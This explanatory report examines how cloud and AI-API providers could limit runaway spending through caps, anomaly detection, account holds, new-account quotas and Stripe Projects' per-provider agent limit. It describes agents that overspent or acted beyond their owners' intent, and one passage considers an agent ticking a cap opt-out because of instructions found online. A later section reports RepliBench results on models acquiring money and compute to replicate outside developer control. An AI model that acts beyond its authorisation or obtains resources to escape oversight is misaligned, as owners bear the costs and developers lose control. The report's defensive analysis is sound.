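A provider's measurement of spending can be wrong. In 2025, a fault in Google's billing system produced erroneous charges, and PPC Land reports that some developers were billed more than $70,000 for services they had never used. A provider can cancel a mistaken bill, but if the same error had triggered a hard cap, it would have shut down applications that had spent almost nothing, and a refund would not have brought back the customers they lost.

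Caps also give attackers a new way to cause harm. If somebody wasted a business's outgoing traffic, as some DN42 members did to the agent, a hard cap would save the business money but take its website down for as long as the cap stayed in force. Without a cap, the attacker would have to overwhelm the servers to take the site down.

Lost data is the most serious concern. AWS's optional control for pausing top cost drivers terminates expensive servers after copying their disks, so anything held only in memory disappears. It also deletes reserved capacity for AI models on Bedrock, because AWS cannot pause that capacity. If the customer had fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on the customer's own data, AWS warns that "the model weights are deleted". To recover the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, the customer would have to repeat the training, and that could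 cost more than the overspending the control prevented.

For this customer, AWS's earlier controls may be harsher than reaching the limit, although AWS describes them as gentler. The early control can destroy a model four days before the limit is reached, whereas AWS keeps data for at least 90 days after that point.

Default caps make all of this worse in one way, because they also interrupt people who have never heard of them, such as a small clinic whose booking system a contractor set up two years ago. People who chose an optional cap presumably know it is there. Inattentive customers are the main reason to have a default cap, but they are also the least prepared for one to take effect. AWS says its limits are for experiments, learning and test systems, and for live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable.

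### How a cap could do less harm

Most of the data loss is avoidable. Google's caps delete nothing, and AWS deletes data at the limit only if the customer does nothing for 90 days. A default cap could pause services in the same way and leave the destructive controls off, as AWS already does. Storing the data during the pause still costs money. Google charges the customer, so the bill keeps growing slowly, whereas AWS's deadline ends the cost. A longer deadline with repeated warnings would be a cheap improvement, since storage usually costs little compared with the servers or models that pushed spending to the cap.

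Pausing without deletion still causes an outage, so Heaton recommends treating test and live systems differently. A prototype, test system or internal tool should stop at its cap, but a shop on its busiest day probably should not. Keeping experiments in their own project prevents a cap on them from taking the live system down. For systems that must stay up, Heaton advises sending alerts to more than one person, through a channel that works at night, and deciding beforehand who may act on them.

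Heaton also argues that a provider cannot make this choice for its customers. That is true of an established business with a mixture of systems, but a provider often knows that a project is new, that it has never cost more than $15 a month, or that the customer created a key specifically for an agent. It could cap spending on those projects and keys by default and leave existing live systems alone until their owners choose. Most businesses, as Heaton notes, have never sorted out which of their systems must stay up, so without a default they treat every forgotten experiment as though it must.

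The level of the cap matters as much as where it applies. AWS's minimum is meant to keep limits above normal variation, and a default could be set much higher. At ten times the usual bill, the agency's cap would have been $100 to $150, still about 1% of what the thieves spent. A growing business would rarely multiply its spending by ten in a month, and if it did so gradually, the notices at 50% and 80% would give it days to respond. A business that grew suddenly could still reach the cap, but a provider could reduce the disruption by letting the customer lift the cap from a phone and restoring service in less than an hour.

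With Willison's checkbox, a company that needs continuous service could opt out of a default cap in one click. But the checkbox is meant for a person to read. If an agent opens the account, it might tick the box to prevent future errors, or because instructions it found online recommend doing so. A provider would need to ask the account's owner to confirm the choice through a channel the agent does not control, such as a message to the owner's phone.

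## Cost anomaly detection and holds on suspicious accounts

A spending cap doesn't account for what a customer normally spends. If a company that usually spends $15 a month chooses a $10,000 cap to be safe, a broken agent can spend almost $10,000 before the cap has any effect. Anomaly detection can catch the increase sooner because it compares spending with the customer's history. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer it, but their systems only send alerts. An anomaly hold would also pause the activity.

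### How anomaly detection works

An anomaly detector forecasts a customer's spending, compares the forecast with actual spending and sends a message if the difference is large enough. According to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, the detector for its Azure cloud learns from the last 60 days of usage, so it can allow for patterns such as a jump every Monday. It then checks whether the day's total falls within the expected range.

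The width of that range affects the number of alarms. DoiT, which sells cost-management tools, gives the example of a 90% prediction interval, which should contain 90% of new readings. Even if the model is accurate, one normal reading in ten falls above or below that range. A wider range produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems.

Providers also ignore small differences. By default, AWS emails customers only when spending exceeds the expected amount by more than $100 and more than 40%, according to AWS's *New Cost Explorer users now get Cost Anomaly Detection by default* (2023). A customer who normally spends $1,000 on a service would get an email about an extra $500 but not an extra $300. AWS would not report a jump from $10 to $100, because the increase is only $90. For a large company, the percentage matters more. The accounting agent's $50,000 would trigger an email only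 if the company had expected to spend less than $125,000 on that service.

Slow growth is harder to catch. If an agent's spending rises 5% a day, it more than quadruples in a month, but each day looks much like the one before.

Anomaly detection also has to compare periods of equal length. AWS used to compare the current day's costs so far with the totals for whole days (AWS, 2025). Suppose a customer steadily spends $10 an hour, or $240 a day, and an agent starts spending an extra $50 an hour at 3 a.m. By 6 a.m. the day's total is $210, which is still below the usual $240. AWS now compares the latest 24 hours, which come to $390, with equivalent periods from previous days.

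### What AWS, Google and Microsoft offer

| Service | When it detects unusual spending | Default | Stops spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | About three checks a day, on data up to 24 hours old | Daily email for new users of Cost Explorer | No |
| Google early anomalies | 20–40 minutes after use, for some AI services | Email to billing administrators | No |
| Google standard anomalies | The next day | Email to billing administrators | No |
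| Azure anomaly detection | 36 hours after the day ends | No email until the customer creates an alert | No |

AWS has turned on cost anomaly detection automatically since March 2023, but only for new users of Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing spending. Customers who never enable Cost Explorer have no detection. AWS says it chose to email alerts daily because weekly emails might arrive too late and instant alerts need a notification channel that new accounts don't have.

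The AWS detector also does not cover products that other companies sell through AWS, and AWS lists Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock among them. InfoQ suggested applying anomaly detection to Bedrock specifically, but under AWS's current rules that would not have flagged the agency's $14,000 bill. AWS tells customers to set up a budget alert for third-party charges instead.

Google's early anomalies, introduced in July 2026, are much faster. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* gives an expected delay of 20 to 40 minutes after use. In that time, the DN42 agent would spend $91 to $181 at its average of $272 an hour, and the accounting agent would spend about $17,000 to $33,000 at its rate. The documentation lists the Gemini API and Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, as covered, while Nambi also lists Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Neither list includes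 ordinary rented servers, so Google would report unusual spending on those the next day.

Google has emailed billing administrators about cost anomalies by default since October 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. Customers can choose how large a standard anomaly must be before Google notifies them, but Google sets the thresholds for early anomalies itself.

Azure is the slowest because it waits until 36 hours after the end of the day (UTC) to check for anomalies, so that the data are complete. An agent that went wrong just after midnight could therefore run for 60 hours before Azure detected the anomaly, and at $272 an hour it would have spent about $16,300. Microsoft sends one email per anomaly, and only if someone has created an alert.

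None of these services stops the spending. Customers can build an automatic response, and Microsoft suggests a program that watches a mailbox for the alert email and starts a workflow. Without one, an anomaly email, like any other alert, helps only if someone reads it and acts.

### Why agents are hard to model

Anomaly detection relies on forecasts from past usage, and agents often work in accounts or with services that have none. AWS needs ten days of usage before it can detect anomalies in a service that is new to the customer. Amplifying's tests showed that coding agents often choose services themselves, so an agent may well pick one that its owner has never used. DoiT's *Cost anomalies* describes a similar gap of a few days in its most detailed alerts for new projects, although a large jump can still show up in the service's total. Giving each agent its own account, as InfoQ recommends,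 limits the damage it can do but creates another account with no history.

Legitimate agent work also comes in bursts. An agent may rent no servers for a week and then rent fifty for an hour to run tests. Suppose a simple detector raises an alarm when a day's spending is more than three standard deviations above average. (The standard deviation measures how much spending varies.) Two invented customers both average $100 a day:

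- **A steady business** has a standard deviation of $5, so the alarm sounds above $115.
- **A business with a bursty agent** spends nothing on nine days out of ten and $1,000 on the tenth. Its standard deviation is $300, so the alarm sounds above $1,000.

The detector doesn't flag the agent's normal bursts, but a runaway agent could also spend $1,000 every day without triggering an alert. A lower threshold would flag the runaway agent, but also every normal burst. Commercial detectors use better models, but they still have trouble forecasting work that depends on what someone asks an agent to do the next day.

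Faster data don't fully solve the problem, because spending varies more from hour to hour than from day to day. DoiT reduces this noise by checking its hourly data only at the level of whole services.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when runaway agents are rare. The inputs in this example are invented, and an account-day means one account observed for one day:

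- One account-day in 10,000 includes a runaway.
- The detector catches 90% of runaways.
- It raises a false alarm on 1% of normal account-days.

A provider with a million accounts would have 100 runaways a day and catch 90 of them. The other 999,900 accounts would be normal, but 1% of them, or 9,999, would trigger false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms would be real, or about 1 in 112.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the share of account-days with a runaway, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

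Share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

These odds may be tolerable for an email, since an honest customer would get a false alarm about once every 100 days and could dismiss it in a minute. But customers might learn to ignore the emails, because they would see about 111 false alarms for every real one. An automatic hold on the whole account would be far worse, because honest customers would lose service three or four times a year.

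Holds are worthwhile only if one real catch saves more than 111 wrong holds cost. Suppose a catch saves $6,000, a little less than a fast cap would have saved the DN42 operator. A wrong hold can then cost at most $54 on average, which a small online shop could lose in an hour.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table assumes that the detector still catches 90% of runaways.

| Account-days with a runaway | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
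|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 1 in 2 |

A provider can make holds more likely to catch real runaways by using them only where runaways are more common, perhaps on keys that customers create for agents. It can also reserve holds for extreme cases, for example by sending an email when spending doubles and pausing the activity only when spending rises a hundredfold. This would miss some smaller accidents, but those cost the least.

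Staff could check each alarm before the provider imposes a hold. At ten minutes each, checking 10,089 alarms a day would take about 1,680 hours, a full day's work for 210 people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 23 people could do it, so human review is practical only if the detector is fairly precise.

### How DigitalOcean locked out Raisup

Some providers already hold accounts automatically when they suspect abuse. In May 2019, the cloud company DigitalOcean twice shut down Raisup, a two-person AI start-up, by mistake. Nicolas Beauvais, Raisup's chief technology officer, described the experience on Twitter, and The Register's *DigitalOcean drowned my startup!* (2019) reported his account. DigitalOcean then published a post-mortem, DigitalOcean's *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident*, which gives this timeline in Universal Time:

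- **29 May, 16:43:** Raisup starts ten servers, which run at nearly full processor capacity.
- **29 May, 18:24:** An automated system that looks for cryptocurrency mining locks the account and powers down its servers. Raisup asks for access 13 minutes later.
- **30 May, 06:43:** An employee unlocks the account but does not mark it as approved for heavy processor use.
- **30 May, 09:49:** The automated system locks the account again.
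- **31 May, 15:32:** Another employee refuses to reactivate the account, partly because it shares a login key with an older one.
- **31 May, 19:21:** DigitalOcean restores the account after Beauvais's complaint spreads on social media.

Raisup had no access for about 46 of 49 hours. Its website and databases ran on five DigitalOcean servers, so the whole business went offline. Beauvais said the new servers were running a script that Raisup used periodically to process its data. The script's progress was recorded only in memory, so the shutdown erased it and Raisup had to start the work again. Beauvais also believed that a year of database backups was gone, and worried about explaining this to clients that included Fortune 500 companies. DigitalOcean later said it had not destroyed any of Raisup's resources.

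DigitalOcean's automated system acted quickly, 101 minutes after the servers started, because it checked processor load as well as payments. At the DN42 agent's average rate of spending, a hold that quick would have kept the bill to about $460. But a batch of new servers running at full capacity could be the work of a cryptocurrency miner, a runaway agent or a company processing its data. DigitalOcean's safeguard for customers with a good payment history didn't apply to Raisup, which was running on credit and had no clear history.

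Human review then made the mistake worse. DigitalOcean says most customers who appeal a lock are abusing the service. If so, abuse is much more common among its flagged accounts than in the example with 1 real alarm in 112. That makes automatic locks easier to justify, but it also gives reviewers a reason to doubt the honest customers who appeal.

DigitalOcean said it was considering several changes:

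- Two employees would have to review an appeal before a final refusal.
- Employees would write an explanation for each refusal instead of using a template.
- The automated system would no longer power down accounts more than 90 days old, and staff would review those cases.
- An account that an employee had unlocked would be exempt from automatic action for a time.
- Support staff would handle locked accounts around the clock.

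Under the 90-day rule, thieves who stole the keys to an old account could keep spending until an employee reviewed the case.

Beauvais got the account back through publicity, which most customers can't rely on. In *Why the recent "Digital Ocean killed my company" incident scares the hell* (2019), the founder of Checkly, who then ran the monitoring company alone, thought it would probably not survive a similar lock. The founder had backups and servers in several regions, but no online following.

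### Delayed payments at UK banks

UK banks can hold a single payment without freezing the whole account. Under a 2024 law, they can delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate, as the government explained in *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. Previously, they had to process or refuse it by the end of the next business day. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK Government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024), the bank must tell the customer about the delay, explain how to unblock the payment and cover any resulting interest or late fees.

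The Treasury expected the law to bring a net benefit of £87.7 million, nearly all from banks reimbursing fewer fraud victims. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks such forecasts, reports that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments would raise a fraud alert. That is 0.04–0.24% of all payments, well below the 1% false-alarm rate in the example, although that rate was per account-day rather than per payment.

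The forecast is uncertain. An earlier version gave 16 million to 27 million alerts because of a spreadsheet error. The £87.7 million also excludes the cost of delays to legitimate payments, which the Treasury discussed but did not estimate. RPC rated the plan for monitoring the law's effects as weak, partly because it did not specify what data regulators would collect.

Authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, has since fallen on one measure. Losses through Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, fell by about 21%, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives the reduction as £73 million a year and about 35,000 cases.

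However, these results come from a review of a different policy, which requires banks to reimburse eligible victims. That policy and the power to delay payments both began in October 2024. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*, the reviewers used monthly data from 23 payment companies and interviews to judge what would have happened without the fraud policies. Banks that have to repay victims have more reason to stop suspicious payments, so delays may have contributed to the fall, but the headline figures do not isolate the effect of delays.

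However, Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that losses from this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The policy may still have kept losses lower than they would otherwise have been, and the two sources may not cover the same payments, but the increase is a reason for caution about the 21% figure.

The most important missing figure is the number of legitimate payments that banks have delayed. When the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, consulted on guidance for the new power, some respondents worried about such delays. Others feared that a list of risk factors would push banks to delay any payment that matched one. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* describes a survey of 50 firms about fraud prevention, which the regulators conducted partly to fill gaps in their data. The UK experience is therefore more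 useful for designing holds than for measuring their effects.

### Making wrong holds cheaper

Any automatic hold will sometimes be wrong, so providers need to limit the harm each mistake does. DigitalOcean could have paused only Raisup's ten new servers, which would have stopped the data processing but kept the five servers that ran the business online. When the database company MongoDB accidentally locked some customers out in 2025, it left their databases running, according to its *Accounts Locked Out* (2025).

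A partial pause works best when the unusual spending comes from new resources. It would have suited the DN42 agent, which kept adding servers. The accounting agent was making calls with access it already had, so the provider would have needed to pause that agent's key and leave the company's other keys working.

Quick review also matters. If a business loses $50 an hour while offline, a 12-hour shutdown costs it $600, and 111 wrong shutdowns cost about $66,600. That is far more than the $6,000 saved by catching one runaway. If a ten-minute partial pause costs an honest customer $5, the 111 mistakes cost $555.

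The owner can do most of this reviewing. A provider could describe the unusual spending in a message to the owner's phone and ask whether to continue. This would not work against fraud by the account holder, because a cryptocurrency miner using a stolen card would say yes. But when an agent gets out of control or a thief steals a key, the owner is the victim and has reason to answer honestly. If the owner is asleep, the new activity stays paused until morning and everything else keeps running.

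Customers could also announce bursts in advance, as DN42 asks its members to do with scans. A company might tell its provider to expect fifty servers for two hours, at a cost of up to $200, and the provider would pause only usage beyond those limits. Raisup ran its script periodically, so it could have done this easily. An agent could draft the announcement, but the owner should approve it, since a confused agent might announce a burst that is itself a mistake.

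The provider's incentives should reflect both kinds of error. If a provider absorbs the cost of runaway spending but pays nothing when it interrupts an honest customer, it has a reason to impose too many holds. The UK rule on interest and late fees makes banks pay for part of the harm from a mistaken delay. A cloud provider could give customers a credit for each hour of a mistaken hold. The credit would rarely cover a shop's lost sales, but it would give the provider a reason to review holds quickly.

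## Limits on new accounts

New-account limits protect customers before an account has enough history for an anomaly hold. Unlike the spending caps at Google Cloud and AWS, these limits are on by default. They would stop many runaway agents early, but some limits rise so easily that an account could outgrow them in a day.

### Where new accounts start

AWS limits rented servers by counting their virtual processors. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default limit of five virtual processors for standard servers in each Region, AWS's name for a group of data centres in one area. The default is zero for servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. AWS gives the same two figures for China. If a customer tries to exceed a quota, the request fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service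 quotas*.

On an account with these defaults, the DN42 agent could not have started even one of its 48-processor servers, so its user's account presumably had much higher quotas. AWS has given some customers limits far above these defaults. In *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, a post on AWS's question-and-answer site from 2024 or earlier, a customer with a quota of five processors quotes an AWS page listing a standard limit of 1,152, with a note that new accounts might start lower.

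Limits on email are stricter. AWS places every new account on Amazon SES, its email-sending service, in a restricted test mode called a sandbox. Customers in the sandbox can send 200 messages a day, and only to addresses or domains they have verified, according to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*. An agent acting in error could not email 50,000 strangers from such an account. AWS also blocks the port that mail servers use to pass messages to each other, so an agent can't easily get around the sandbox by running a mail server on a rented machine.

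Companies that sell access to AI models set their limits in dollars. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a free tier with a limit of $100 a month and three paid tiers based on the total credit a customer has bought. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its Start, Build and Scale tiers. Anthropic assigns these tiers automatically, based on usage history and the account's standing. Purchases do not move a customer to a higher tier, but customers can request higher limits once they are using half of their current ones, as Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains.

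| Service | New account | What raises the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS standard servers | 5 virtual processors per Region | Use, or a request |
| AWS GPU servers | None | A request |
| Amazon SES email | 200 messages a day to verified addresses | A request |
| OpenAI API | $500 a month after buying $5 of credit | $100 of credit allows $5,000 a month; $500 allows $200,000 |
| Anthropic API | $500 a month or less | Usage history, or a request |

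Prepaid credit adds another limit, because OpenAI rejects requests once the credit runs out. A free plan that ends with its credit works the same way and cannot produce a bill. Free credit on an ordinary paid account is riskier, and the hobbyist with the £11,550 bill had this arrangement. At AWS, only customers on a paid plan can create a spend limit, so the upgrade is the natural time to set one.

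### A new account's first day

Anthropic's published limits for its Start tier cap a new account's spending at $500 a month. They also allow the account 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, an account using that full allowance would spend $12 a minute, reach the cap in about 42 minutes, and then stop until the next month.

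| Tier | Monthly cap | Fastest spending on one model | Most in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $720 an hour | $500 |
| Build | $1,000 | $1,800 an hour | $1,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | $3,600 an hour | $86,400 |

An established account in the Scale tier could spend about 170 times as much as the new one. Using three such models at once, each with its own rate limits, it could reach its full $200,000 cap within a day, or 400 times as much as the new account. Most of the difference comes from the monthly cap, since the established account can spend only five times as fast on each model. A $50,000 accident like the accounting agent's would stop at about $500 on a new account but would use only a quarter of an established account's cap.

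The actual first-day figure may be lower, because Anthropic starts some new organisations in an Evaluation tier with smaller, unpublished limits. It could also be higher for an account opened on the last evening of a month, because the cap resets at midnight Universal Time on the first. That account could spend $500 before midnight and another $500 after.

OpenAI's limit can rise during the first day. A customer who buys $5 of credit can spend only that $5 until they buy more, even though the monthly limit is $500. But OpenAI upgrades accounts automatically when total purchases reach each threshold, and its table lists no waiting period. If the customer had turned on automatic top-up, a runaway agent could trigger enough purchases to pass $500 in total and raise the limit to $200,000 that same day. A declined card or a fraud check might stop the purchases sooner.

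OpenAI used to make customers wait as well as pay before they could reach its highest spending limit. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a post on its developer forum, reproduces an earlier table in which the top tier allowed $10,000 a month and required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first one. Customers now get 20 times that limit for half the money, with no wait. Anthropic also had lower caps as recently as October 2025, when $5 of credit allowed $100 of spending a month and $400 allowed $5,000. The higher limits suit customers whose agents do a lot of legitimate work, but they also allow larger accidents.

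### Why one limit cannot prevent both accidents and fraud

Anthropic gives both fraud and unintentional overspending as reasons for its limits. AWS says its email sandbox helps prevent unauthorised use, accidental sends and unexpected charges. A low limit helps with all of these while an account is new, but the goals of preventing abuse and preventing accidents conflict when the provider decides whether to raise the limit.

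Someone who buys $500 of OpenAI credit over two years, or about $21 a month, ends up with a monthly limit of $200,000, roughly 9,600 times their average monthly spending. The payments are fairly good evidence that the customer is not a fraudster, but no evidence that the customer wants to be able to spend $200,000 a month.

OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set lower limits, but customers have to do it themselves. A provider could instead keep two limits for each customer. The first is the most it will let the customer spend, which rises with the payment record. The second is a default cap, perhaps ten times the customer's usual spending, which rises only when the owner agrees. The customer who spends $21 a month would have a cap of about $210 and could raise it at any time without a review.

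Waiting periods limit fraud because a stolen card works only until its owner or the bank notices. If that takes ten days, a thief facing a 30-day wait never reaches the top tier. Some banks impose a similar wait when a customer adds a new payee. Both waits also delay honest customers. OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures in their documentation for how much fraud their limits prevent, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI lost much protection by dropping the wait.

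Limits that depend on an account's age also do nothing for an old account with stolen keys, such as the three-person agency's.

### Agents that obtain computing power on their own

New-account limits could also make it harder for an agent to acquire servers without anyone's approval. An AI system might use such servers to run copies of itself that its developers do not control and could not easily shut down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests for the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

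The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access.

The tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would face in real conditions, where the Institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. However, these results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do, because agents have improved a great deal since then.

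If agents are already fairly good at signing up and paying, a provider shouldn't rely on the sign-up form to keep them out. Quotas still apply after an agent has opened an account. Five virtual processors and no GPUs are not enough to run a leading AI model, and an account can't build a record of using GPU servers if it isn't allowed to start them. The agent would have to request GPU access, which gives the provider a second chance to ask who is responsible.

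Automatic quota increases weaken this protection, because an agent could do ordinary work on small servers, pay its bills and wait for its quota to grow. The same behaviour from a person would be a good reason to trust them with more. To guard against unsupervised agents, a provider would need to raise the important quotas only when a person it has identified asks. This matters more now that agents can open accounts through the payment company Stripe.

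Even then, an agent doesn't need a new account if someone has given it credentials for an old one, as the DN42 operator did.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that companies selling computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They compare this with banking, where companies have to identify customers, keep records and act against illicit transfers. Cloud companies would have four roles:

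- **Security:** protecting AI models and data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** recording how much computing power customers use.
- **Verification:** checking who customers are and whether their reports to regulators are accurate.
- **Enforcement:** restricting customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers already hold much of the necessary information. Billing records and basic technical data can indicate how much computing power a job used, and probably whether the customer was training a model or running one. Providers cannot currently check finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

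The proposal is aimed at developers of the most advanced models, whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent renting a few servers would be far too small to attract attention. But one of the paper's examples of enforcement is relevant to such an agent. A provider could disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, by copying itself from machine to machine.

The US government has proposed customer identification but not required it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train highly capable AI models. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI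 Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted. The rule would not require checks on American customers, but Heim and colleagues want to extend checks to the largest of them.

Export controls now push some data centres to find out who their customers are. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) made rigorous customer checks a condition of certain chip exports to China, to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Since 19 November, sellers have also needed a licence for advanced AI chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These rules concern large amounts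 of computing power and where a customer is based, so they don't affect an agent that opens a small account with an American owner's card.

### Objections to limits and identity checks

Privacy was a prominent objection to the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department it had "grave concerns" about harm to users who value the security of their personal and commercial information. Heim and colleagues reply that oversight can rely mostly on information that providers already collect. That answer is reasonable for records of computing use, but less so for copies of passports, which a thief could steal from the provider.

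ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services but calls the proposed rule's measures ineffective. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* summarises a related complaint, that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the US to avoid the checks. Heim and colleagues accept this risk and consider adoption by many countries essential. An agent could also move, and it would lose much less than a company with years of data stored at one provider.

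The burden would fall unevenly. If an identity check costs a provider $3, that is trivial for a customer who spends $10,000 a month but more than half the price of a $5 server. Small providers would have fewer customers to share the cost of building the system. People in poorer countries may lack the cards or documents that a provider accepts, and OpenAI's $500 threshold is a much larger share of a typical income there. Anthropic avoids the spending threshold by making no tier depend on a purchase. Any business without a record may have to wait for capacity it needs on its first day, or face suspicion when it uses a lot at once, as Raisup did.

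A provider could meet several of these objections by letting anyone with a working payment method open a small account, and asking for identification only when a customer wants GPUs or a high spending limit. A student could still rent a $5 server without showing identification. An AI start-up would have to identify itself early, but in return it could get a higher quota immediately instead of waiting weeks to build a record.

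Someone can evade the limits on small anonymous accounts by opening many of them. A hundred accounts, each with a $500 monthly limit, allow $50,000 of spending a month. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their limits to a whole organisation, so creating more keys doesn't help, but registering more organisations might. AWS's server quotas apply separately in each Region, so one account using ten Regions could run 50 virtual processors. The GPU quota is zero, so opening more accounts doesn't provide any GPUs.

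Providers can look for accounts that share a card, an address or a login key and apply one limit to the group. Thieves with many stolen cards can avoid some of these matches, and honest customers can trigger them by accident, as Raisup did with its shared login key. When accounts match, it is therefore better to keep their combined limit low until someone has checked them than to close them.

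## The $100 monthly limit for agents in Stripe Projects

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe launched a protocol that lets AI agents open accounts and buy services for their users. By default, an agent could spend up to $100 a month at each provider. Stripe designed this limit for agents and attached it to the payment method, so it applies even at a provider that has no cap of its own. However, it does not limit an agent's total spending across providers, and it can block a payment while the usage being charged for continues.

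### How an agent signs up and pays

The agent works through Stripe Projects, a tool that people and agents control by typing commands. Cloudflare (2026) describes three stages:

1. The agent requests a catalogue of services and picks one that suits the user's request.
2. Stripe, where the user has already signed in, vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one and returns credentials that the agent can use.
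3. For a paid service, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token in place of the card number. Cloudflare charges purchases, subscriptions and metered usage to the token.

The agent never sees the card number and pays with a token instead. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, each token works for only one seller, has a maximum amount and an expiry date, and can be revoked at any time. These limits make a stolen token worth much less to a thief than a stolen card.

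InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. But Stripe shows how to add a monthly analytics plan with prompts switched off and the provider's terms accepted automatically. Once somebody has signed in and registered a card, an agent could buy a service without the user's involvement.

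| Step | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|
| Sign in to Stripe | Yes |
| Register a payment method | Yes |
| Give access to an existing provider account | Yes |
| Open a new provider account | No |
| Accept the provider's terms | Yes, according to Cloudflare, but Stripe's tool can accept them automatically |
| Buy a service within the limit | No |

### What the limit covers

Lahtinen (2026), in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*, explains how the limit works at Prisma, which sells databases. Prisma's Pro plan costs $49 a month plus charges for heavy use, and both count towards the limit. If an upgrade costs more than the limit allows, Prisma rejects it before anything changes. With a $100 limit, an agent could buy the Pro plan and have $51 left for extra usage, but it could not buy the $129 Business plan.

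The limit would also help with a failure that the developer Patrick Hughes describes in InfoQ's report. An agent gets stuck in a retry loop, each retry triggers a Stripe charge, and a $5 task costs $400 by morning. If one provider made all those charges to a token with a $100 limit, Stripe would refuse further charges once the total reached $100.

Usage that a provider bills afterwards is harder to limit, because the provider has already supplied the service when Stripe refuses the charge. Suppose a provider with Prisma's prices bills extra usage at the end of the month, and an agent on the $49 plan has used $80 worth. Only $51 of the limit remains, so the $80 charge fails. Orb's *Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide to using the tokens with Orb's billing software, explains that Orb does not then try the customer's ordinary card, because that would circumvent the limit. The provider can wait for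 the limit to reset or ask for a new token. If it waits, the $80 charge leaves only $20 of the next month's limit, which is too little for the $49 subscription.

The user may still owe the money, since a failed payment does not normally cancel a debt. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* calls the limit "an authorization limit, not a lifecycle policy", and warns platforms not to assume that reaching it will delete a service or keep it running. The limit is a hard cap only if the provider stops the service when the user reaches it, and a provider that continues the service and bills later is extending credit. Lahtinen says the user's total spending can't quietly exceed the limit, but for metered usage that depends on the provider.

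Some charges may bypass the token. The *Stripe Apps Agreement* (Stripe, 2026) requires providers to use Stripe's payment service for the initial sale but not for later billing or upgrades. If a provider later charged the customer's card directly, the token's limit would not apply. Kernel, which runs web browsers for agents, may keep existing customers on their current billing arrangements, so those customers cannot rely on Stripe's limit to control what an agent spends there.

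### Who can raise the limit

The default may no longer be $100 everywhere. Kernel's documentation says it is often $50 and warns customers to check their limit before buying its $200 plan. Stripe's current instructions for setting a limit don't mention a default amount. Platforms that build Stripe's system into their own products choose the limit themselves. Stripe's sample request for these platforms uses $50, which may explain Kernel's figure.

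In June, Banna announced in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that users could set a different limit for each provider. For example, a user could allow $20 a month for an AI model and $150 for hosting.

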